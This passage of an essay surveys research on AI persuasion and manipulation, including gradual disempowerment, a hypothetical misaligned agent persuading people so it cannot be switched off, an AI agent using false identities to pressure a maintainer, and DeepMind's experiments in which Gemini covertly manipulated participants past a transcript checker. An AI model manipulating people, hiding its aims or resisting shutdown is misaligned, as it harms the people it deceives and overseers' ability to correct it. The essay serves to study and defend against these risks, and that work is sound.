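Hackenburg and colleagues also make the case for the opposite outcome. Cheap advocacy could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, and AI that persuades by supplying information could leave citizens better informed. I expect small groups to benefit most where the rules already guarantee both sides a hearing, such as in a planning inquiry. A group that could never afford a skilled advocate can now submit a good case to the inquiry, and someone has to read it. Whether citizens benefit depends on how accurate the information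 is, as discussed earlier, and on whether they can tell which claims matter when many arrive quickly.

Powerful actors might not want everybody to agree with them. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policy but may want the opposite policy later. Large shifts in opinion are disproportionately harder to achieve than small ones, so near-unanimous support now would make a later reversal more difficult.

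For example, let the cost be the square of the shift in percentage points. The elite favours a policy that 70% of people support, and there is an even chance that it will want to reverse the policy next year. A reversal would need support to fall to 50%, where the model lets the elite choose. The expected costs are:

Do nothing now: ½ × 20² = 200

Lower support by 7 points now: 7² + ½ × 13² = 133.5

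An elite gains by weakening support for a policy it currently wants if the policy is worth enough to it. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and cheaper persuasion brings opinion closer to that split sooner.

Two opposed elites that alternate in power face a different problem, because an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to win back. Each therefore has a reason to push opinion to a point where reversing it would take the other side more effort than the policy is worth. Competition can then produce a more united public whose opinion has deliberately been made hard to change.

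The model uses no data, and it assumes that once the elite shifts public opinion, it stays shifted. The experts' contest gives reason to doubt that assumption, because most of the AI's effect faded within months. If the elite had to keep persuading people to maintain the shift, it would gain much less from shifting opinion in advance.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose influence without anybody trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument, which in shortened form goes:

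1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people wherever AI does the job better or more cheaply.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases will count for less.
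4. Economies, states and cultures influence one another, so a loss in one will spread to the others.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the power to direct their society.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and how they spend it shows producers what they want. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer supply that money.

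States depend on people in a similar way. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and its soldiers and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines might need its citizens even less.

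Culture has depended on people too, because an idea that ruined everyone who believed it would eventually run out of believers. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small, mostly harmless precedent. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

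In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Persuasion matters in both because it affects whether people resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on changing public opinion and the law, which may then increase their profits.

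Using one system to repair another can create a new dependence. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens won't starve, but they will rely for their living on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that many people might become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for larger payments would be their only way to get ahead.

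### Why people might keep their influence

The argument depends most on its third premise, for which the evidence from existing societies is mixed. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court their votes. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built when a state needed its people can evidently outlast some of that need. But Norway still taxes its citizens and depends on their work, pensioners live among people who are still employed, and no modern state has yet stopped needing most of its population.

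*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described "very rough" critique, disputes that people would lose power if they lost their wages. It argues that they would still receive the income from AI because they would own the companies and machines, and that they could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. People would also remain the audience for culture. Those who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

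Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. It is very unequal, as the critique accepts, and depends on a state that enforces property rights. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but in this future she could not. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. An audience can do little to correct the programmes it watches if those programmes have formed its taste.

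The critique's better objection is that a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. The author therefore thinks control by a small human elite is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. This assumes that alignment works, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them want. The author is much more worried if it doesn't.

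Someone can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's government acts in the King's name, though he decides almost none of what it does. But people noticed English kings losing their power, since it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to establish that Parliament could overrule them. I find the critique convincing on this point. For most citizens, however, losing their influence to a few dozen people would hardly be better than losing it to nobody in particular.

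Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out organised opposition. In his view, they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may start a political conflict long before that happens. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

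The critic is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* has no detailed account of a society fighting back. It does discuss strikes, boycotts and protest, but argues that they will lose their force. Bus drivers can win a strike while a city needs them to drive most of its buses, but not once all the buses drive themselves. The critic suggests dealing with problems as they appear, because people will understand them better then. That works only if the problems become obvious while people can still withhold something that society needs.

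Handing over decisions may also not be bad. The critique argues that aligned AI might govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake. A tenant loses nothing by letting an assistant bargain well for her if she can dismiss it. A society would also need to be able to change its mind, including when its AI advisers disagree with it.

### AI systems with aims of their own

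So far, the persuaders have served people or institutions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider a hypothetical AI agent that is more capable than people and wants something they don't. The part of their argument that concerns persuasion is roughly this:

1. Training gives a very capable agent an aim that its developers did not intend.
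2. The agent needs people to achieve it, because people run power stations, make computer chips and could switch it off.
3. It can persuade enough people to help before anyone stops it.
4. It gains resources and protection that people can no longer take away.

Simple systems do develop unintended aims. In one video-game experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Researchers disagree about whether training will give far more capable agents dangerous aims, and Bengio and colleagues themselves call the likelihood of such a catastrophe unknown.

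Superhuman persuasion has been compared to an adult talking a child into something against the child's interests. The adult knows more, reasons better and may be willing to ignore ethical limits. An AI agent could build trust for a long time before using it, or nudge someone who was already choosing between two options. In a strict hierarchy, it would need to convince only the person in charge, not the public. A dictator might help it in return for technological or political advantages.

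A language model has already persuaded a company insider of something nobody intended. Burtell and Woodside recount that in 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came to believe that the model was sentient, and went public after Google put him on leave. His supervisor had dismissed the claim, so his belief did not change what the company did. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

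The third premise looks weakest because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a failed attempt at persuasion can expose the plan. Suppose each person the agent approaches has a 5% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 36% after 20 people (0.95²⁰) and about 8% after 50, but 95% if the agent needs to approach only one powerful person. Subtle nudges would also lower the risk of exposure each time, because the person might notice nothing worth reporting. Spreading important decisions among several people who can question one another therefore gives some protection, even if each of them is fairly easy to persuade.

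Burtell and Woodside describe a version with no secret plan. If machines held most persuasive power, people might gradually come to believe whatever the machines tended to express. Those beliefs might suit the few people who run the systems, or make consumers more predictable and profitable. False ideas could also last longer, because a chatbot can quickly invent an explanation for each fact that doesn't fit. This scenario requires much less of the AI than a planned takeover, and it overlaps with concentration and gradual disempowerment.

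### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

All these dangers grow if AI becomes far more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues draw an analogy with the board game Go, in which AI systems found strategies that the best players had not imagined. People have some defences against familiar kinds of manipulation, but these might fail against kinds they have never encountered.

However, Go suits machines unusually well because the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise by playing against itself. Someone listening to an argument can change the subject or leave, and a program can't practise persuasion as well on a copy of itself, because the copy is a poor substitute for a human listener.

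Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players compete for territory, is a closer comparison. According to Burtell and Woodside, researchers trained an agent on a version without conversation, entirely by having it play against itself. It beat people in a two-player game, but did extremely badly when it joined bots that had learned from human play. Meta's later system Cicero combined a model of what people were likely to do with the ability to chat, and came first in a tournament against 21 people. So a machine can become very good at dealing with people, but it seems to need a lot of data about them, which takes longer to collect than data from games against itself.

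The advantage measured so far may also be near a limit. In the experts' contest, slowing the AI and shortening its messages cut its claims from about 37 to 12 and its effect by 4.2 points. If the number of claims caused the whole difference and every doubling has the same effect, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. But the AI already wrote around 1,760 words in a typical conversation, and reading them at 240 words a minute would take over seven minutes. Twice as many would fill the whole 14-minute conversation and leave no time to reply. More text therefore can't add much in a conversation of that length, although better-chosen claims or longer relationships might.

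People have sources for their beliefs outside any one conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot may change someone's view of a distant war more easily than her view of her own street, which she can see for herself. Afterwards she still talks to friends and reads newspapers, and she can get opposing arguments from rival chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Platforms may also keep out many AI persuaders by verifying their users' identities.

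These limits apply less where one system supplies most of what a person hears, or where rivals share the same bias. Bengio and colleagues add that AI agents might cooperate against people if that served each agent's goals, in which case nobody would counter their persuasion.

How persuasive an AI would have to be depends on the danger. Swinging an election requires changing many people's minds slightly, and their limited attention is a serious obstacle. An agent trying to avoid being switched off might need to change only one engineer's mind, but by a lot. Average effects hide large changes in individuals, such as the minority described earlier whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 40 points or more. Those people had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas an engineer would risk her job and might have colleagues who objected. I know of no experiment that has tested how far an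 AI system could shift one carefully chosen person's views over several months under those conditions.

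## What people can do to protect their own judgement

Someone who knows that a chatbot can out-argue her might decide to ignore its arguments altogether. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019) defends a policy of this kind in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained to him that many people hear a valid argument and still reject its conclusion. Alexander points out that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person. If such a person believed every argument she couldn't answer, she would end up believing whatever the cleverest speaker wanted. It can therefore be sensible not to treat an argument's being convincing as a reason to believe it.

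Suppose a listener hears arguments for 100 claims, half of them true. She gains 1 point for each true claim she believes, loses 2 for each false one, and scores 0 if she believes nothing. Ordinary speakers argue convincingly for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Very skilled speakers do so for 96% and 90%.

| | Ordinary speakers | Very skilled speakers |
|---|---|---|
| True claims argued convincingly | 40 | 48 |
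| False claims argued convincingly | 10 | 45 |
| Chance that a convincingly argued claim is true | 80% | 52% |
| Score if she believes every convincing argument | +20 | −42 |

When the speakers are skilled, she is right to ignore their arguments, but she then misses all 50 true claims. To do better than 0, she needs some way to tell true claims from false ones, or honest speakers from dishonest ones. A defence that only makes her more stubborn keeps her from forming true beliefs as well as false ones.

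In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, talking to Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one, compared with working alone. Talking to Claude would therefore improve accuracy on average only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time (15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1)).

### Labels

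*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest defence, a label saying that a machine wrote the text. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, and the AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is indistinguishable from zero. The label called the model an expert, so a plainer or more sceptical one might have had a different effect.

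A more obvious label did no better at reducing persuasion in a live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a campaign's chatbot. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label and a banner that stayed on screen. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked with an AI, so participants learned almost nothing new from the label.

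Labelling a chatbot as an AI has made it less persuasive in some studies of health beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue people out of conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 13 when the researchers passed it off as a person, such as a journalist or a student. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking with a human, which may have left a more trusting group and exaggerated the difference. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no such difference for conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have since become warier of chatbots and pay more attention to the source when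 their own health is at stake.

The chatbot in that experiment was correcting false beliefs, so people who knew it was an AI kept more of those beliefs. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar result from Ji and Zhang, who found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

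Labels look more useful on pictures than on written arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-made images. Across two experiments, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, although the words "AI-generated" alone hardly affected whether people said they would share the post. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded the scene, so people have less reason to believe a picture once they learn that software made it. Whether an argument about housing policy is sound doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

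### Warnings about the persuader's aim

A third group in the British experiment saw the same AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points, about half its size in the other groups. These participants reported arguing back more in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label, so leaving early does not explain the smaller effect. They thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it.

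A much vaguer warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 American participants. Some were told that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked with a model that argued about politics, usually against their own view. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). The reduction was 1.8 points in the larger experiment, on housing policy, and a little over 3 points in the other, on 15 political questions. Telling people which side the model would take, in addition to the warning, had no detectable further benefit. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but its findings agree well with the British result, which came from a different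 team.

Neither experiment shows whether warned people became better at telling good arguments from bad. Orchinik and Rand chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they note that warnings may work differently on questions of fact. On the quiz, a warning that simply halved Claude's influence would raise people's accuracy from 61.9% to 66.1% if Claude argued for the right answer a quarter of the time, but lower it from 75.6% to 72.9% if Claude did so three-quarters of the time.

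There is some evidence of this drawback. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions. When the researchers led people to see the model as politically biased, it persuaded them less. They also became less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots slightly less in general. But trust in AI did not fall detectably in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, perhaps because their warning described what any language model can do rather than a political bias.

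Warnings have also failed, making no difference to the people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete and little to the shoppers in the bookshop experiment. Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately shoppers could pick out the books the chatbot had promoted, and even those who saw both a warning and "Sponsored" labels averaged only 35%. One possible explanation is that people in a political argument already have a view, which they can defend once they know someone is attacking it. A shopper looking for a novel has no such view, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others anyway.

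### Inoculation and lessons about AI

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. He proposed that people who practise on a weakened version of a persuasive attack will resist the full version better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes applying the idea to AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which Banas and Rains found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. It also describes a field experiment on YouTube, where 90-second videos in the advertising slot showed about 5.4 million users weakened examples of emotional language, false choices and scapegoating.

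Learning to spot scapegoating may give people no defence against the most persuasive chatbots, which rely on other methods, such as calmly stating dozens of facts. A better way to inoculate people against chatbots might be to show them one model arguing both sides of a question equally convincingly, but this is still only an idea.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people how models become persuasive. They built a game in which the player plays a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that earn the highest reward. Their 274 American participants either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel.

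People who played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than people who watched the video. If half of the video watchers complied, about 37% of the players would. The plausible range is 4% to 65% lower odds, so the game may be very effective or nearly useless. Players also rated their own AI literacy higher, but this did not explain why they resisted better.

Players may also have been better at distinguishing the charity from the chatbot with no cause. Among people who paid, players gave more than video-watchers to the charity (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot ($43 compared with $61). But these groups were small, and players were less likely to give to the charity at all.

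All these successful warnings and lessons came shortly before the conversation, and the researchers measured their effects in the same session. The benefit might therefore disappear within days. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also suggests that people might stop noticing disclosures after seeing many of them.

### Slowing the exchange

When researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it lost its lead over coached debaters. There is only indirect evidence that such limits work when listeners set them themselves.

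One such limit is to ask the chatbot for only its three best reasons, then close the window and look them up. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking three would take six minutes, while checking all 37 claims in a typical AI conversation from the experts' contest would take 74. This should catch some false claims, but it doesn't protect against a one-sided choice of true ones, because the chatbot still picks the three.

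Waiting before making a decision might help because persuasion fades. A month after a conversation like those in the *Science* experiments, more than half of the effect would be gone. The effect of good arguments fades too, so people could write down what convinced them and check it while they wait.

In the bookshop experiment, participants could reconsider their choice after learning which books had sponsors. The share who kept their book fell just as much among those who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout as among those whom the chatbot had steered without labels. A second decision after the conversation may therefore achieve something that a label during it does not, if only for a few people. However, the researchers had also just revealed the purpose of the experiment, which a shop would not do.

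### An assistant that checks the claims

A person can't look up facts as fast as a chatbot produces them, but another chatbot can. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, a second chatbot more than undid the effect of the first by rebutting its false claims. The researchers already knew that the first chatbot had misled people, whereas a personal assistant would have to detect that itself, and be right often enough that its user did not switch it off.

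*Proactive Defense* (2025) examines models that detect persuasion attacks and try to make content more resistant to them. GPT models were much better at detection than open models. The researchers assessed the protected content with software that rates qualities such as emotion and attitude, which is a poor substitute for testing how readers respond. Fan and colleagues also cite research in which software recognised blatant AI persuasion fairly easily but had difficulty detecting subtle cues.

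Even a perfect fact-checker can't reveal what a chatbot has left out. For that, the listener needs someone with a reason to tell her.

### When competing persuaders reveal more

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their work on the prosecutor and the judge to several persuaders. In the earlier example, the judge convicted 60 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent, because their 50% chance of guilt just met her threshold. Now suppose a defence lawyer, who wants as many acquittals as possible, can order further tests and must also report the results truthfully.

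The lawyer begins by proving that one of the 60 is guilty. That leaves 29 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so the chance that any one of them is guilty falls to 49% and the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor responds by proving that one of them is innocent. That leaves 29 of each, and the judge convicts all 58. The lawyer then proves another one guilty, and they continue until the judge knows exactly who is guilty, because one side can gain by revealing more as long as any doubt remains.

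This result depends on each side being able to discover and report whatever would help it. If the defence lawyer can't afford any tests, all 60 convictions stand. They also stand if both lawyers earn a fee for every conviction, because neither has a reason to clear anyone. Two shopping assistants that both earn commission on expensive flights would share a similar bias, and a traveller who consulted both might never hear about a cheaper flight.

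The model also assumes that the judge understands everything she hears and knows that none of it is false. Someone who listens to two chatbots may have to weigh 74 claims instead of 37, and some of those claims may be untrue.

### Watching two AIs argue

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from hearing both sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical questions that few people know much about, such as the history of US policy on supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Before and after reading the debate, participants chose which statement they believed.

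In the debate group, the share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Debate was a modest help, since that group's final score was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

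People's confidence afterwards helped indicate whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues combined these participants with another group that had read debates, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Combining several people's separate judgements, with more weight for the confident ones, produced the best result, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve results.

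Both debaters were copies of one model, so a listener may be able to get useful counterarguments by asking a single chatbot to argue each side in turn. This seems safest on subjects where the chatbot's developer has no stake. The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review are less encouraging. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

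*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) identifies two further problems. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had an advantage. Models also tended to favour the position the judge already held, so an assistant meant to challenge its user might end up agreeing with her, leaving both persuaders on the same side.

### Who controls the assistant, and who can afford it

Few people will read a debate before every purchase. They might prefer an assistant that reads both sides and reports which is right, but much would depend on how well it judges. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If assistants that judge well remain expensive, poorer customers could have worse protection than everyone else against the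 same persuaders.

Even an expensive assistant can serve the company that runs it rather than its user. If it filters messages before she sees them, the company gains much of the influence she wanted to deny to others. The company knows more about her than any campaign does, and she can't easily notice what the assistant has removed. A company that sells advertising would have a reason to block its rivals' adverts and let its own through.

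A subscription reduces this conflict of interest, but people who can't pay might have to use assistants funded by advertisers. A library, consumer group or government could offer an assistant to everybody, although citizens would have good reason not to let a government filter political messages. Whoever runs the assistant, it would be safer to have it comment on messages than hide them, because the user could then read the original and disagree.

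## What developers measure and limit

Users can defend themselves against a chatbot only once it is talking to them, but its developer can test beforehand how well it manipulates people, and can also restrict what it does and who may use it. Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google released in late 2025, is probably the most detailed test of this kind that any developer has published.

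### Testing Gemini on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 by rating a policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or saying which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

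In the first group, people discussed the question with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as winning them over to the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the second, Gemini also had a covert goal, but the researchers did not tell it to manipulate anyone and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The third group had no AI and read cards that favoured one side, so the study measures how much more Gemini achieved than one-sided written material.

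Afterwards, the researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. People who had started neutral or on the persuader's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining way to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. People who had started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could also put some of their bonus behind their view, by donating it to a campaign group, investing it in the plan they had just made, or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. (The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements.)

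The study's counts give these shares of participants:

| Subject | Outcome | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini with only a covert goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Committed money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Committed money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
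| Health | Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| | Committed money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In finance, both versions of Gemini clearly beat the cards on all three measures. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, the share of people whose beliefs strengthened rose from 17% to 49%. That is just under three times as many people, although the study reports it as an odds ratio of 4.76, which could be misread as nearly five times as many. The money result is harder to interpret because it seems to count everyone who invested their bonus, including people who rejected Gemini's advice and backed their own plan.

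In public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more beliefs than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. In health, Gemini did better than the cards only at flipping beliefs, and only when told to manipulate. When given just a covert goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

The researchers conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but they acknowledge that this ranking depends partly on the cards used for comparison. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance. It looked weak in health because the cards there worked unusually well. Perhaps this was because the health cards took the form of reviews by people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

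The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but committed money more often. However, these comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so the differences may reflect how willing people in each country are to donate or buy supplements in general. They don't show that Gemini manipulates Indians more or less easily than Britons, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from British or American volunteers apply elsewhere.

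### What a transcript check misses

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying a group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The checker found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

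One of these two versions of Gemini used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other, but they had almost the same effect on people's policy views, and no other outcome differed detectably. An auditor who saw only the transcripts would probably have judged the version that used the techniques less often to be much safer. Under the definition by Susser and colleagues, that version might still count as manipulative because it concealed its aim.

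People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the difference, because Gemini didn't use them at random. For example, it may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

The study shows a mismatch between technique and success only for public policy. In three of the four comparisons of belief change in finance and health, Gemini did better when told to manipulate. The researchers did not count the techniques in those conversations, because they had validated the checker only on policy. Manipulation may work better on someone choosing between two unfamiliar sleeping tablets than on someone who already has political opinions. The researchers claim only that how often a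 model uses manipulative techniques does not consistently predict how well it succeeds, not that the techniques make no difference.

The checker was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but 57% accurate on borderline messages labelled by other people. On a small sample of these messages, experts and laypeople agreed no more than they would have by chance. Using simulated participants would make testing cheaper, but it changed the results. With them, the share of replies containing a manipulative technique rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only a covert goal. When the researchers just asked Gemini to help simulated people decide, the share was 1.9%.

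Measuring efficacy alone is not enough either, since it doesn't show whether honest or manipulative arguments changed people's minds. Even together, the two measurements can't show how well Gemini might manipulate a lonely person over several months, because they come from short conversations between strangers and a chatbot, and the researchers had to avoid causing real harm.

### Where developers draw the line

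A test restricts a developer only if some result would oblige the developer to act. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, called a critical capability level. Under the current version (3.1) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, a model reaches the level if, in its conversations with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this would likely result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

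Google DeepMind assesses how close a new model is to this level before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches it, the company normally requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It does not recommend more costly protection, because harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

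The framework gives no figure at which the level begins. Gemini nearly tripled the share of people who strengthened a financial preference, but readers can't tell whether that is close to the threshold. For some other risks, including biological weapons, the framework also has a lower level that covers significant but not severe harm, though it has none for manipulation.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its original Preparedness Framework, which serves the same purpose, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), stating that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." To qualify, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either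 immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. Severity is an obvious candidate, because the framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and a manipulated election might do neither. Persuasion may also fail the last criterion, since its effects usually fade, although an election result stands even if voters later return to their earlier views.

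According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI adds that many of the challenges need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and mentions its support for standards and state laws on identifying AI-made content. The experiments on labels showed that identifying such content may help with misleading pictures but does little about written arguments.

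The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category". OpenAI uses this second list for risks that don't yet meet its criteria, and promised to keep developing tests for them and to publish summaries where feasible. Other critics spoke to Fortune (2025). Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion because further training made a small model about as persuasive as a far larger one, as described earlier.

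The lack of large effects outside the laboratory gives OpenAI's decision some support. It is harder to see why the company left persuasion off the second list, since it says it is still studying the subject. OpenAI may yet reconsider. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, though for reasons related to cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

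Anthropic has studied persuasion without committing to a threshold. In 2024, it published measurements of how persuasive its models were. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October that year, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because it did not think the capability was well enough understood. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so that reasoning may not reflect its current position. It has continued to measure related behaviour, including the sycophancy and disempowerment described earlier.

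### The European code of practice

A company that writes its own framework can remove a risk from it, as OpenAI did. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes this harder for companies that sign it. The Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act separately bans some manipulative systems.

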